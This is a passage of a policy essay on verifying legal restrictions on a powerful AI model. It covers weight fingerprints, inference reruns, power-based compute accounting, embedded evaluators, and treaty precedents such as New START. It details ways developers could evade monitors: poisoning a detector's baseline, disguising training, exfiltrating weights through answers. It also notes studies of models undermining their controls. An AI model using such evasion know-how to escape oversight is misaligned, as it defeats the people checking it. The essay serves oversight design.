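The last three could start fairly soon. Baker and colleagues expect determined states to get around the technical layers until much more research is done. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also judged that most methods needed years of work, but thought letting inspectors into data centres could often make up for missing technology.

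The six layers also target only the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, which is what training a new frontier model takes. Copying a file takes no AI chips, and retraining an existing model may take very few, so methods from this literature may miss the easiest ways to break a restriction order.

### Is the tested model the one serving customers?

The inspector can start by recomputing the hash, or fingerprint, of the weights file on the developer's servers and comparing it with the one recorded during testing. This takes little computing and reveals no trade secrets, because nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the weights. But a match proves only that the right file is on the disk, and the servers could still be running another one. If the order lets approved customers use an unrestricted version, as Anthropic's did with Mythos, the inspector also needs a fingerprint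 of that version and a way to check who accesses it.

Attestation links the fingerprint to the machine that runs the model. A chip with secure boot starts only with approved system software, which can record which model it loads. The chip then signs that record with a secret key that the chip's owner should be unable to read. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets an inspector test a model without seeing its weights and without revealing the tests to the developer. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and the software group OpenMined.

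Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current chips would withstand a determined attacker. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own technologies of this kind and those of its rival AMD. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after making the chip, and replacing four million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, would cost about $120 billion.

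An inspector who doesn't trust the chips can check the model's answers instead. The developer stores its customers' requests and the answers they received. The inspector picks some requests at random, runs them through the declared model on separate machines and compares the results with the stored answers. If a rerun always exposes a substituted answer, the chance of catching at least one is calculated the same way as an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in repeated attempts.

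Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of exposing a developer that misreports one record in a thousand. That chance is the same however busy the service is. But if only one answer in a million comes from the unrestricted model, 3,200 checks have only a 0.3% chance of finding one, and a service that gives 100 million answers a day would give 100 from that model every day.

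A model can also answer the same request differently because the software often chooses words partly at random and small rounding differences can change the result. Baker and colleagues suggest recording the random numbers, rerunning whole batches of requests together and using whole-number arithmetic. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) instead estimates how likely the declared model was to produce the recorded answer, so the match need not be exact. Its tests used downloadable models with up to 30 billion parameters.

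Storing the records costs roughly 0.01% as much as running the model. Secrecy is harder, because the inspector needs both the weights and the customers' private text. Baker and colleagues propose a "trusted cluster", in which the inspector supplies and runs the machines while the developer controls what leaves the room, ideally just a pass or a fail. Scher and Thiergart say such shared infrastructure would be difficult to achieve.

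A dishonest developer could also leave the unrestricted model's answers out of the records. To prevent this, Cankaya and colleagues have designed a gateway that would fingerprint all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The developer would later have to produce data matching any fingerprint the inspector chose. An optical splitter would let the developer see everything the inspector receives, so neither side would have to trust the other's processor. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. The gateway would not detect a model whose results stay inside the building, and it depends on inspectors finding every cable.

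### Does another copy exist?

The order can require an inventory of every stored copy, including backups. Access logs record who reads or copies each one. An inspector can check the inventory against the logs and look for transfers big enough to contain the model. The inspector learns how the developer organises its storage and staff, but does not see the weights.

These records help show that the inventory is correct, but they are much weaker evidence that it is complete. An administrator who can copy the weights may also be able to edit the log, so each entry should go immediately to a machine that the developer cannot alter. Even a perfect log will not show copies made before it was switched on, such as one an engineer made a week before the order.

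Some orders will let the developer keep the original model, perhaps to resume selling it when the order ends. The developer could then encrypt that copy and divide the key so that neither the developer nor the inspector can open it alone. Seals and cameras would protect the drive that holds it. This resembles the arrangement at Alexandria, where parts of the French ships' armament went ashore in the care of French authorities. Storing the model this way reveals almost nothing about it, but secures only the copy on that drive.

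If the order requires deletion, the inspector can fill a drive with random data and later ask for all of it back. A drive that returns every byte has no room left for the weights, provided the inspector knows its true capacity. Chips need a separate check, because they hold the weights in working memory while the model runs. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how Nvidia's confidential computing system uses cryptographically signed commands to overwrite freed memory. This clears the chip's memory but does not delete stored files.

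Each of these checks covers a particular place, and nobody can list every place where a terabyte of data might be, so an inspector can never prove that no other copy exists. Interviews help less here than with a large training project, because one person can copy a file without telling anyone. Many people could reveal that a large training project had broken the rules, since the published credits for GPT-4 list 287 contributors and those for Google's Gemini list 1,254.

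A more realistic aim is to make a copy slow to get out and difficult to use. Scher and Thiergart suggest security strong enough to keep the weights inside a data centre, and close monitoring of the centre. Without these measures, someone could copy the weights out quickly. A terabyte takes 80 seconds to transfer at 100 gigabits a second, the speed Cankaya and colleagues call typical for one link at a data centre's edge.

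A thief might instead hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* estimates that rerun checks would lengthen the theft of a one-terabyte model from about one day to more than 200, assuming the service sends out about a terabyte a day. The checks that confirm which model customers get can therefore also slow this kind of theft, but they can't stop someone from walking out with the weights on a drive.

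Running a stolen copy takes little equipment. Thirteen H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, can just hold a terabyte of weights. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a treaty proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would still allow groups of up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. Even under one of the strictest proposals for AI, a small group of people could run an illicit copy on unmonitored chips.

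### Is anyone rebuilding the capability?

Rebuilding a capability takes computing power, which leaves more traces than copying does. In compute accounting, the developer declares what its chips have been doing, and the inspector reruns random pieces of that work to check the declaration. The inspector then estimates the chips' total work, usually from their power use, and subtracts the declared work to find how much is unaccounted for.

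Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that such estimates would be imprecise. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) quantifies that imprecision using measurements on Nvidia's A100 chip. Even if the inspector knows that the declared work ran, a power meter alone cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity.

This figure arises because the energy needed for one operation varies. In 16-bit arithmetic it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers the chip was multiplying. A developer can do its declared work with numbers that need little energy, let the inspector assume numbers that need more, and use the difference for hidden work. In the worst case, the declared work takes up 42% of the machine's time. The hidden work fills the other 58% in 8-bit arithmetic, which runs twice as fast,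 so the figure is 0.58 × 2 = 1.16.

That is a cautious upper limit, and a real developer might not reach it. But the researchers constructed a schedule that hid at least 41%. If the inspector can also rerun the declared work under matching conditions, and the rules are as strict as possible, the limit falls to 5.9%.

Other methods are designed to recognise the type of work a chip is doing. Training repeats a cycle of calculation and updating, so the chip's power use follows a more regular pattern than when it is answering customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) noted that nobody had systematically tested such methods against deliberate evasion, but later trials did. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reported that two earlier detectors identified ordinary workloads with 97% and 98% accuracy, but that their detection rates fell as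 low as 48% and 43% against some disguised training.

Kimpson tried the reverse approach, recording what permitted work looks like and flagging everything else. A probe on the power supply of a single H200 chip recorded the current for 23.4 hours. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training disguised in any of five ways. It caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

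This is a better result than Scher and Thiergart expected from power readings in 2024, but it comes from one chip running a tiny model of 168 million parameters, and the cheater in the trial did not adjust its disguises to the detector. A bigger weakness is that the alarm threshold depends on a recording of permitted work, which a developer could contaminate. In one test, slipping 18 five-second stretches of training into that recording made the detector miss one kind of disguised training completely. A developer could defeat the check with 90 seconds of cheating on the day the inspector set it up. A simple test would not have exposed the problem, because the detector still recognised undisguised training.

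A sensor on every chip would be expensive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a single power meter for a whole site. The simulated meter detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes. Only one disguise worked, which was to vary the amount of work in each training step drastically. This hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, though the meter still caught at least 87% of such runs over a day. In small experiments, the disguise also increased the computing power needed for training by 93–267%. That increase would be a heavy burden for a developer secretly training a new frontier model, but it would hardly matter for a retraining job that takes minutes.

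In all these trials, training itself counts as the violation, but a restricted developer stays in business and trains models every week. A power meter gives much the same readings whether a model is being retrained to hack or to translate better. The inspector could ask the developer to serve customers on separate chips, where any training would be suspicious. On the training chips, the inspector would have to examine the code and data and rerun random segments of the training. This would expose the developer's most valuable secrets, and Baker and colleagues list code and data designed to fool such reruns as an unsolved problem.

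Distillation is even harder to detect. A developer that keeps an unrestricted model for approved customers could have it solve thousands of hacking tasks, then train the restricted model on the solutions. The power readings would look like ordinary serving followed by ordinary training. The inspector would need to compare the training data with a log of everything the unrestricted model produced, including its output for the developer's own staff.

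Customers can also distil the model elsewhere, although classifiers such as Fable's may block some attempts. Cloud companies can check who rents their chips, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites as a precedent the identity checks on foreign customers under President Biden's 2023 executive order. But such checks do not cover customers that use their own chips.

### How long would a hidden share need?

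Consider a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips, which draws about 10 megawatts. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- The inspector cannot account for 5.9% of its capacity, equal to 590 chips. This is the best result for power accounting, although it comes from an older type of chip.
- Each chip can do 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training achieves half of that. Baker and colleagues use this speed for the H100 and call 50% common in training.
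- The model has a trillion parameters, all of which it uses for every token. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token.

The hidden share can then do about 5 × 10²² operations a day (590 × 0.99 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400). If it ran at the chips' full rated speed, the times below would halve.

| Task or limit | Operations | Time on the hidden share |
|---|---|---|
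| Retraining on 30 million tokens | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 5 minutes |
| Retraining on 10 billion tokens | 6 × 10²² | 1.2 days |
| Proposed treaty limit on post-training | 10²³ | 2 days |
| Proposed treaty limit on a whole training run | 10²⁴ | 20 days |
| Reporting threshold in the 2023 US executive order | 10²⁶ | 5.4 years |

The first row is based on O'Brien and colleagues' biology experiments, in which less than 30 million tokens of retraining defeated safeguards added after the original training. The 10 billion token figure for a model trained on filtered data is again invented. A frontier model might need more or less than either amount. Both treaty limits come from the proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists them alongside the limits in other proposals. Post-training is any training after the main stage.

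These limits would work well against a secret project to train a new frontier model, which would need the hidden share for years. Retraining that takes little compute would stay below them. Even the job with 10 billion tokens uses only 6% of the treaty's limit for a whole run, and is also below its stricter limit on post-training. The treaty would also require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² operations, which would cover the larger job but not the smaller one, which uses less than a fiftieth of that amount.

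Limits on the connections between chips have the same gap. Scher and Thiergart think one promising approach is to divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with links between groups that can carry answers to customers but not the data exchanged in a large training run. A single group could still retrain the model on 30 million tokens in about 24 minutes, or on 10 billion in five and a half days.

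Suppose the order requires that the developer need at least eight days to restore the capability. For the job with 10 billion tokens, the inspector would have to keep the unaccounted share below about 88 chips, or 0.9% of the data centre. That is nearly seven times better than today's best result for power accounting, but it may be achievable. For the job with 30 million tokens, which the whole data centre could do in 18 seconds, the share would have to stay below a quarter of one chip.

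Compute accounting might therefore one day support a restriction that relies on filtered training data, but it cannot support one that relies on unlearning. A detector that recognises training within seconds is more likely to work for unlearning, but only on chips where the order bans all training.

### The methods from the inspector's side

| Method | What the inspector needs | Trade secrets exposed | Readiness in late 2026 | Main weakness |
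|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the weights | Access to the file | Almost none | Usable now | Does not show which file is running |
| Attestation | Chips with secure boot and a protected key | Few | Early versions exist | Attackers have broken similar features |
| Rerunning answers | Stored requests and a trusted cluster | Weights and customers' data, inside the cluster | Tested on smaller models | Misses rare or unrecorded answers |
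| Fingerprinting traffic | A gateway on every outside link | Few, until the inspector asks for the data | Design only | Misses work whose results stay inside |
| Inventory and access logs | The developer's storage records | Storage layout and staff activity | Usable now | Misses unlisted and earlier copies |
| Sealed storage | Seals, cameras and half of the key | Almost none | Usable now | Covers only the sealed copy |
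| Proof of erasure | Control of the drive and its true capacity | Almost none | Feasible for single drives | Says nothing about other drives |
| Compute accounting | Power meters, work records and reruns | Code, data and weights, unless a trusted cluster protects them | Laboratory measurements | Leaves at least 5.9% unaccounted for |
| Classifying workloads | Sensors and a supervised recording | Type and timing of work | One-chip trial and simulations | Cannot separate permitted from forbidden training |
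| Interviews and whistleblowers | Private contact with staff | Whatever staff disclose | Usable now | One person can make a copy in secret |

### What a government can check at home, and what a rival can check

A government can use the law to fill many of the technical gaps within its own borders. It can make false declarations a crime, demand records from cloud companies and electricity suppliers, and send inspectors to count chips and calculate fingerprints. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start physically checking chips immediately in any data centre they can enter. A domestic inspector could also supervise how permitted work is recorded, which would prevent the trick that defeated Kimpson's detector. Legal powers cannot reveal a drive that nobody mentions, but the threat of prison gives employees a reason not to hide one.

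A rival state has none of these powers and must work from outside unless the other government cooperates. Satellites need no permission, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect them to find most undisguised data centres of 10,000 H100s or more, because the cooling equipment is unusually large for a building of that size. In the study they rely on, a classifier for satellite images missed only four sites, all smaller than 10 megawatts. Aircraft show more detail but need access to the other country's airspace, and getting electricity records requires help from its utilities. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could go undetected if a state is actively hiding it.

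Tracking chips may be more reliable than looking for buildings, since only a handful of companies make the most advanced chips. But Koopmanschap and Barten cite data linking only 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. They think further work could trace many of the rest, but around a million would still be unaccounted for.

A small retraining run needs far fewer chips. One hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container that looks from the outside like ordinary commercial equipment, so a rival that could spot every large data centre in the country would still miss them. Under the assumptions above, they could retrain a trillion-parameter model on 30 million tokens in half an hour, or on 10 billion in a week.

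Rival states could see more if they agreed to install gateways, trusted clusters and sensors that both sides had examined. A foreign inspector could use this equipment to check which model a declared data centre was running. The equipment would not reveal whether the developer's own government had kept a copy, and a state is unlikely to let a rival search its intelligence agencies' computers, so the rival would have to rely on its spies to find out.

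## Inspectors, doubting outsiders and the response to a breach

These checks work only if someone has the right to enter the data centre, read the storage records and question the staff. In late 2026, the outsiders with the most access to American AI developers were there by invitation. A restriction order would need inspectors with firmer rights, a way to reassure states that cannot inspect, and a plan for responding to a breach.

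### What inspectors must be allowed to do

Inspectors need to arrive unannounced at least some of the time, because a developer can delete a file in seconds. But the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978) that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the employer turns them away. They can get one by showing that the visit follows a neutral inspection plan. An AI inspectorate could keep a standing plan of random visits and ask a judge to approve it in advance.

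Inspectors should see the inventory of stored models, the access logs, the training records and approved users' requests to the unrestricted version. They should be able to test the weights with the safeguards off, but on the developer's premises, so that no further copy leaves the building. They should also see versions that the developer never sells. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version, shortly before release, could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development.

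Inspectors should interview staff in private, without a manager or company lawyer in the room. Baker and colleagues favour whistleblower programmes that are confidential and narrow in scope, so that employees can report violations to the inspector without publishing trade secrets. They also suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a violation, as nuclear inspectors can. Otherwise, a developer hiding a violation would do better to refuse an inspection than to let inspectors find it.

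Finally, inspectors should be free to publish their conclusion and to say what they were unable to check.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun receiving "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. They can use roughly the same internal tools as the company's risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

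Anthropic gave up the right to veto METR's reports, but it can still require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. These include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

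These terms are better than evaluators used to get. Contracts quoted in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required testers to get the company's written approval before publishing. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published on 20 October 2026, was still covered by terms agreed before the announcement. Those terms let Anthropic veto publication or redact anything, though according to the review it made no redactions.

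Anthropic used its redaction powers more heavily two weeks later. METR had spent 11 weeks studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and had interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). For this study, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a wider right than the one it described in October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could describe the important gaps and share its main conclusions freely, but readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

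METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

METR's independence is disputed. According to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), Anthropic does not pay METR, and METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees. Its money comes from individuals, charities and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that money is only part of the problem. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant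 with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company could not revoke. Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic gave up its veto, but Anthropic could still revoke whatever authority METR has.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison leaves out the examiners' legal powers. Federal law lets examiners of national banks question a bank's officers under oath, and the bank cannot make them leave.

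### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee level" access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

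Each assessor is examining something different. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

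Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the staff who take part, decides on each request for further access, and can ask for redactions of any non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Transluce accepts no payment and can report which requests OpenAI refused. It describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

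Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo may publish what employees tell it in interviews only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. This rule would matter a great deal under a restriction order. Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something, and OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge.

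### Could either arrangement verify a legal restriction?

Neither could do so at present. The OpenAI assessors are studying whether models misbehave, whereas verifying a restriction order would require checking whether a capability is gone and whether anyone has kept a copy that still has it. An unrestricted copy that OpenAI kept for itself would be an internal-only model, which Transluce cannot write about. If an employee told Apollo about such a copy, Apollo could not publish this without OpenAI's confirmation or evidence of its own.

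METR's position at Anthropic is stronger. Six people working in the building for months might well notice staff using a model the company was supposed to have disarmed. But the announced terms do not oblige Anthropic to give them access to every storage system, and a false answer to METR would not be an offence in the way that a false statement to a federal inspector can be.

Another objection, made by Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that talk of auditing AI safety is premature because companies do not make standardised claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. A restriction order partly avoids this difficulty. An outsider can test the claim that "this version produced no working attack in 3,000 attempts". The claim that "no other copy exists" is also clear, but no auditor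 could fully confirm it.

A state agency would have the powers that invited evaluators lack, but it would have weaknesses of its own.

| | State agency with powers in law | Evaluators invited by the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | By right, with a warrant if necessary | By permission, which the developer can withdraw |
| Records | Can demand them | See what their accounts can open |
| Interviews | Can compel answers | Depend on willing staff |
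| Weights | Can order tests on any version | Get the versions the developer agrees to |
| Expertise | Has to compete with the industry for staff | Often strong, but in small teams |
| Publication | At the mercy of government secrecy | Subject to the developer's redactions |
| Independence | From the developer, but not from the government | From the government, but less so from the developer |

Inspectors' independence from the government matters because the government may want the capability for itself. If the National Security Agency kept a copy, an inspection agency that reports to the same president would find it hard to say so publicly.

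The best arrangement is probably a state agency that holds the legal powers and brings in independent evaluators to do the testing. The evaluators should have a right to send their full findings to a judge or a congressional committee, so that neither the developer nor the agency can suppress them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to act as an evaluator while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Funding evaluators through a levy on all large developers, and letting the agency choose who inspects whom, would remove the most obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

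### Outsiders who cannot see the evidence

A good inspection does little to reassure an outsider who cannot see the evidence or does not trust the inspector. Britain attacked the French fleet in 1940 partly for this reason. In late 2026 a British parliamentary committee faced a much milder form of the problem when its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in METR's study. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the unredacted report or the missing information, because the material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers advance faster (White 2026). White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

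Britain is friendly to the United States, and its AI Security Institute already works with Anthropic. A rival state could expect to see much less, and might have to decide whether to act on its suspicions. It could try to steal the weights, sabotage a data centre or rush to build the same capability.

An example with invented numbers shows how much reassurance would be enough. Suppose a rival thinks that a secretly retained hacking model would cost it 100, and that acting first would cost it 20. It will act if it puts the chance of cheating above 20%. It begins at 50%. Then an inspector who would detect cheating 80% of the time looks and finds nothing. By Bayes' rule, the chance of cheating falls to

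(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) = 17%,

and the rival holds back. If the inspector would detect cheating only 60% of the time, the chance falls to 29% and the rival still acts. An imperfect inspection can therefore keep the peace, provided the rival believes that the inspector is honest and competent. If it doesn't, a clean report leaves it at 50%.

### Bombers and missile tubes under New START

Some arms control treaties offer a close precedent because they let the owner alter a weapon and keep using it. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 800 launchers and heavy bombers, of which 700 could be deployed. Either country could reduce its count by converting a bomber so that it could no longer carry nuclear weapons, or a missile launcher so that it could no longer launch its missile.

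The two rival states inspected each other. Each side could make up to 18 visits a year, ten to bases for nuclear forces and eight to other places, including sites with converted weapons, and had to give at least 32 hours' notice before its team arrived in the country. To protect secrets, the host could cover its warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Inspectors could use radiation detectors to confirm that an object the host called non-nuclear contained no nuclear material. The two countries carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic stopped them in March 2020.

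Some conversions were easy to check. On the B-1B bomber, American crews welded metal sleeves into the attachment points for nuclear cruise missile racks and removed the cable connectors that nuclear weapons need. Russian inspectors could look at the result. The aircraft still flies conventional missions.

Other conversions caused a dispute that outlasted the inspections. The United States converted 41 B-52H bombers to conventional use and disabled four missile tubes on each of its 14 Ohio-class submarines, 56 in all. In a statement of 5 February 2018, the day the limits took effect, Russia's Foreign Ministry complained that it could not confirm, as the treaty's protocol required, that the bombers and tubes could no longer perform their old role. It also objected that the United States had relabelled some missile silos, four by Russian officials' later count, as training silos, a category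 the treaty did not contain.

The United States had declared 800 launchers and bombers, exactly the treaty's limit. If the disputed 101 still counted, it had 901. Washington maintained that its methods complied with the treaty, and the two sides took the matter to the treaty's consultative commission. They had not settled it when Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, mainly over the war in Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026.

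Russia complained that it could not tell how hard it would be for the United States to put a missile back in a disabled tube. It could make that complaint without showing that the Americans had done so. The treaty gave each side considerable freedom to choose its conversion method, so the two sides argued about whether the method was good enough only after the Americans had done the work. A government that wants a rival to accept that an AI model has been disarmed should agree with that rival on the method and the test before the work begins.

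### Chemical plants turned to peaceful use

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, dealt with reversibility better. It required members to destroy their chemical weapons plants, but a member could ask to convert one to peaceful production in exceptional cases of compelling need. The full membership had to approve each request, on the recommendation of the convention's executive council, and could attach conditions.

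Article V requires a converted plant to be no more capable of going back to making weapons than any other peaceful plant that does not use the most tightly controlled chemicals. A relative test is sensible because a skilled chemist could misuse almost any chemical plant. An AI order could likewise require that the restricted model be no quicker to retrain for hacking than a comparable model that never had the skill. Lee and colleagues' Korean experiment made the same comparison.

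The owner had to destroy the specialised equipment, and international inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons certified the result. For the next ten years, the inspectors had the right to enter the plant freely at any time. The organisation's executive council then decided what further checks the plant needed.

Members declared 97 plants. They destroyed 74 and converted 23, and the organisation has verified all of them. Libya joined in 2004, after the deadline for conversions, so the members amended the rules to let its plant at Rabta make medicines.

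This is a good record for declared plants, but it does not cover what members failed to declare. Syria joined in 2013 and handed over the stockpile it declared, yet the organisation's investigators later found that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons in 2017. An undeclared copy of a model would present the same problem and be much easier to hide than chemical weapons.

Two differences between the treaties probably explain much of the contrast. The chemical inspectors worked for an organisation that no single member controlled, and the members approved each conversion plan before the work was finished. Chemical plants were also less central to national defence than nuclear submarines, so their owners had less to lose by opening them to inspectors.

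### What a rival would need to believe

A rival state would need to believe four separate things before it could relax about a restricted model.

| What the rival must believe | Evidence it could get | What secrecy withholds |
|---|---|---|
| The model on sale lacks the capability | Its own tests as a customer; agreed tests on sealed hardware | The weights and the government's own test questions |
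| The developer keeps no unrestricted copy | Seals and an inventory that a foreign inspector can check | Storage layout and access logs |
| The government keeps no copy | A public promise, backed by a law | Everything inside the intelligence agencies |
| Restoring the capability would take long enough to notice | Results of retraining tests | Training methods and available computing power |

The first belief is the easiest to support. A rival can often buy access to the public model and attack it as hard as it likes. Scher and Thiergart identify three difficulties in testing the weights themselves: confirming that the tested model is the right one, protecting both sides' secrets during the test, and having tests that measure the right thing. Solving the first two depends on secure chips, and they too doubt that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced state.

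The third belief is the hardest to support, and the American order of June 2026 could not have supported it. Government agencies were on the list of approved users within two weeks, so the order had reserved the capability rather than disabled it. A Chinese official who assumed that American intelligence could use Mythos would probably have been right. A government in that position should not claim to have disabled the capability, but it could truthfully say that it had closed it to criminals and most private users. That might interest a rival that worries about the same criminals.

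A government that had promised to use the model only for defence could go further by reporting each flaw the model found to the software's maker, which would then publish a repair that a rival could see. Each repair would also make the capability less useful for attack. The rival could not tell whether the government was withholding some flaws, but a steady flow of repairs would be better evidence than a declaration.

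If China restricted one of its own developers in the same way, each government would have a reason to accept inspections in order to conduct its own, as the United States and Russia did under New START.

### Responding to a breach

The armistice of 1940 gave Germany one formal remedy for a French breach, which was to end the armistice. A government whose only remedy is a takeover faces a similar choice between overlooking a small breach and wrecking the arrangement. An order should therefore provide for milder steps first:

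1. a query, which the developer must answer by a deadline;
2. correction, followed by a new test;
3. a wider inspection of other sites, logs and staff;
4. suspension of the model;
5. penalties;
6. takeover.

These steps run from mild to severe, but taking them strictly in order may be too slow. Suppose inspectors visit weekly and the developer's staff need ten days to restore the capability by retraining. In the worst case, the retraining begins just after a visit, and the inspectors discover it at the next one, on day 7. If the query then takes one day, correction three, the wider inspection seven and the suspension order one, the government stops the model on day 19, nine days after the capability became usable.

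Suspension should therefore come early and provisionally, with the investigation afterwards.

| Day | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Breach begins | Staff start retraining the restricted model |
| 7 | Query | Inspectors find an undeclared version; the government freezes all copying of weights and demands an explanation within 24 hours |
| 8 | Provisional suspension | The explanation fails; the developer must stop both the model and the retraining |
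| 10 | Restoration time | The capability would have become usable |
| 11 | Correction | The developer must have removed the undeclared version and reinstalled the declared one |
| 15 | Review | An independent reviewer confirms or ends the suspension |
| 18 | Wider inspection ends | Inspectors report on other sites, logs and interviews |
| 25 | Retest and penalties | The model returns if it passes; the government seeks fines if the breach was deliberate |

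Detection and response now take eight days, which leaves two to spare. The suspension has to stop the retraining as well as sales, or the developer's staff could finish it. The developer has a day to offer an innocent explanation before the suspension affects customers. A developer that has only filed a record late should get a correction notice and no suspension.

This timetable works only if restoring the capability takes days. If staff can restore it by switching off a safeguard classifier, the later steps only establish who was responsible. The timetable also doesn't help if inspectors never find a hidden copy.

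Penalties have to account for breaches that go undetected. If a breach is worth $1 billion to the developer and inspectors catch 30% of such breaches, the fine must exceed about $3.3 billion to make cheating unprofitable. The AI Kill Switch Act proposes fines of $20 million a day, which would take 167 days to reach that total. Prison for executives who sign false declarations might deter more at less cost to the company's customers.

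The more severe steps also need protection against abuse. If verification equipment can also be used for enforcement, Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action. For a takeover, a government could require a finding by the inspector, a request by the responsible department and the consent of a judge. The grounds should be narrow, such as a hidden, unrestricted copy of the model, repeated deception or a continued refusal to admit inspectors. Even then, the government could begin by taking custody of only the weights.

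### If the arrangement collapses

Germany got so little at Toulon largely because the French Navy had decided in advance what to do with its ships if Germany tried to seize them. A restriction order should likewise specify what happens to the weights if the arrangement breaks down, because by then the two sides may not be speaking, and each may fear that the other is about to copy the weights.

Encryption can make a model unusable without destroying it, an option the French crews did not have with their ships. The developer, the government and a custodian acceptable to both could each hold one share of the key to the sealed copy of the unrestricted model, with any two shares enough to open it. If two holders destroyed their shares, nobody could ever open that copy, even with physical possession of the drive. This would be equivalent to scuttling a ship, but only if no other copy of the model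 existed.

The right response depends on the cause of the collapse:

- **A court strikes down the order.** The custodian and the developer unlock the model, and the developer resumes control.
- **The developer goes bankrupt or a foreign buyer acquires it.** The model stays locked until the buyer accepts the same terms.
- **Someone is about to steal the weights.** Staff lock every running copy at once and ask questions later.
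- **The government tries to use the model for something it promised not to do.** The custodian and the developer may destroy their shares.

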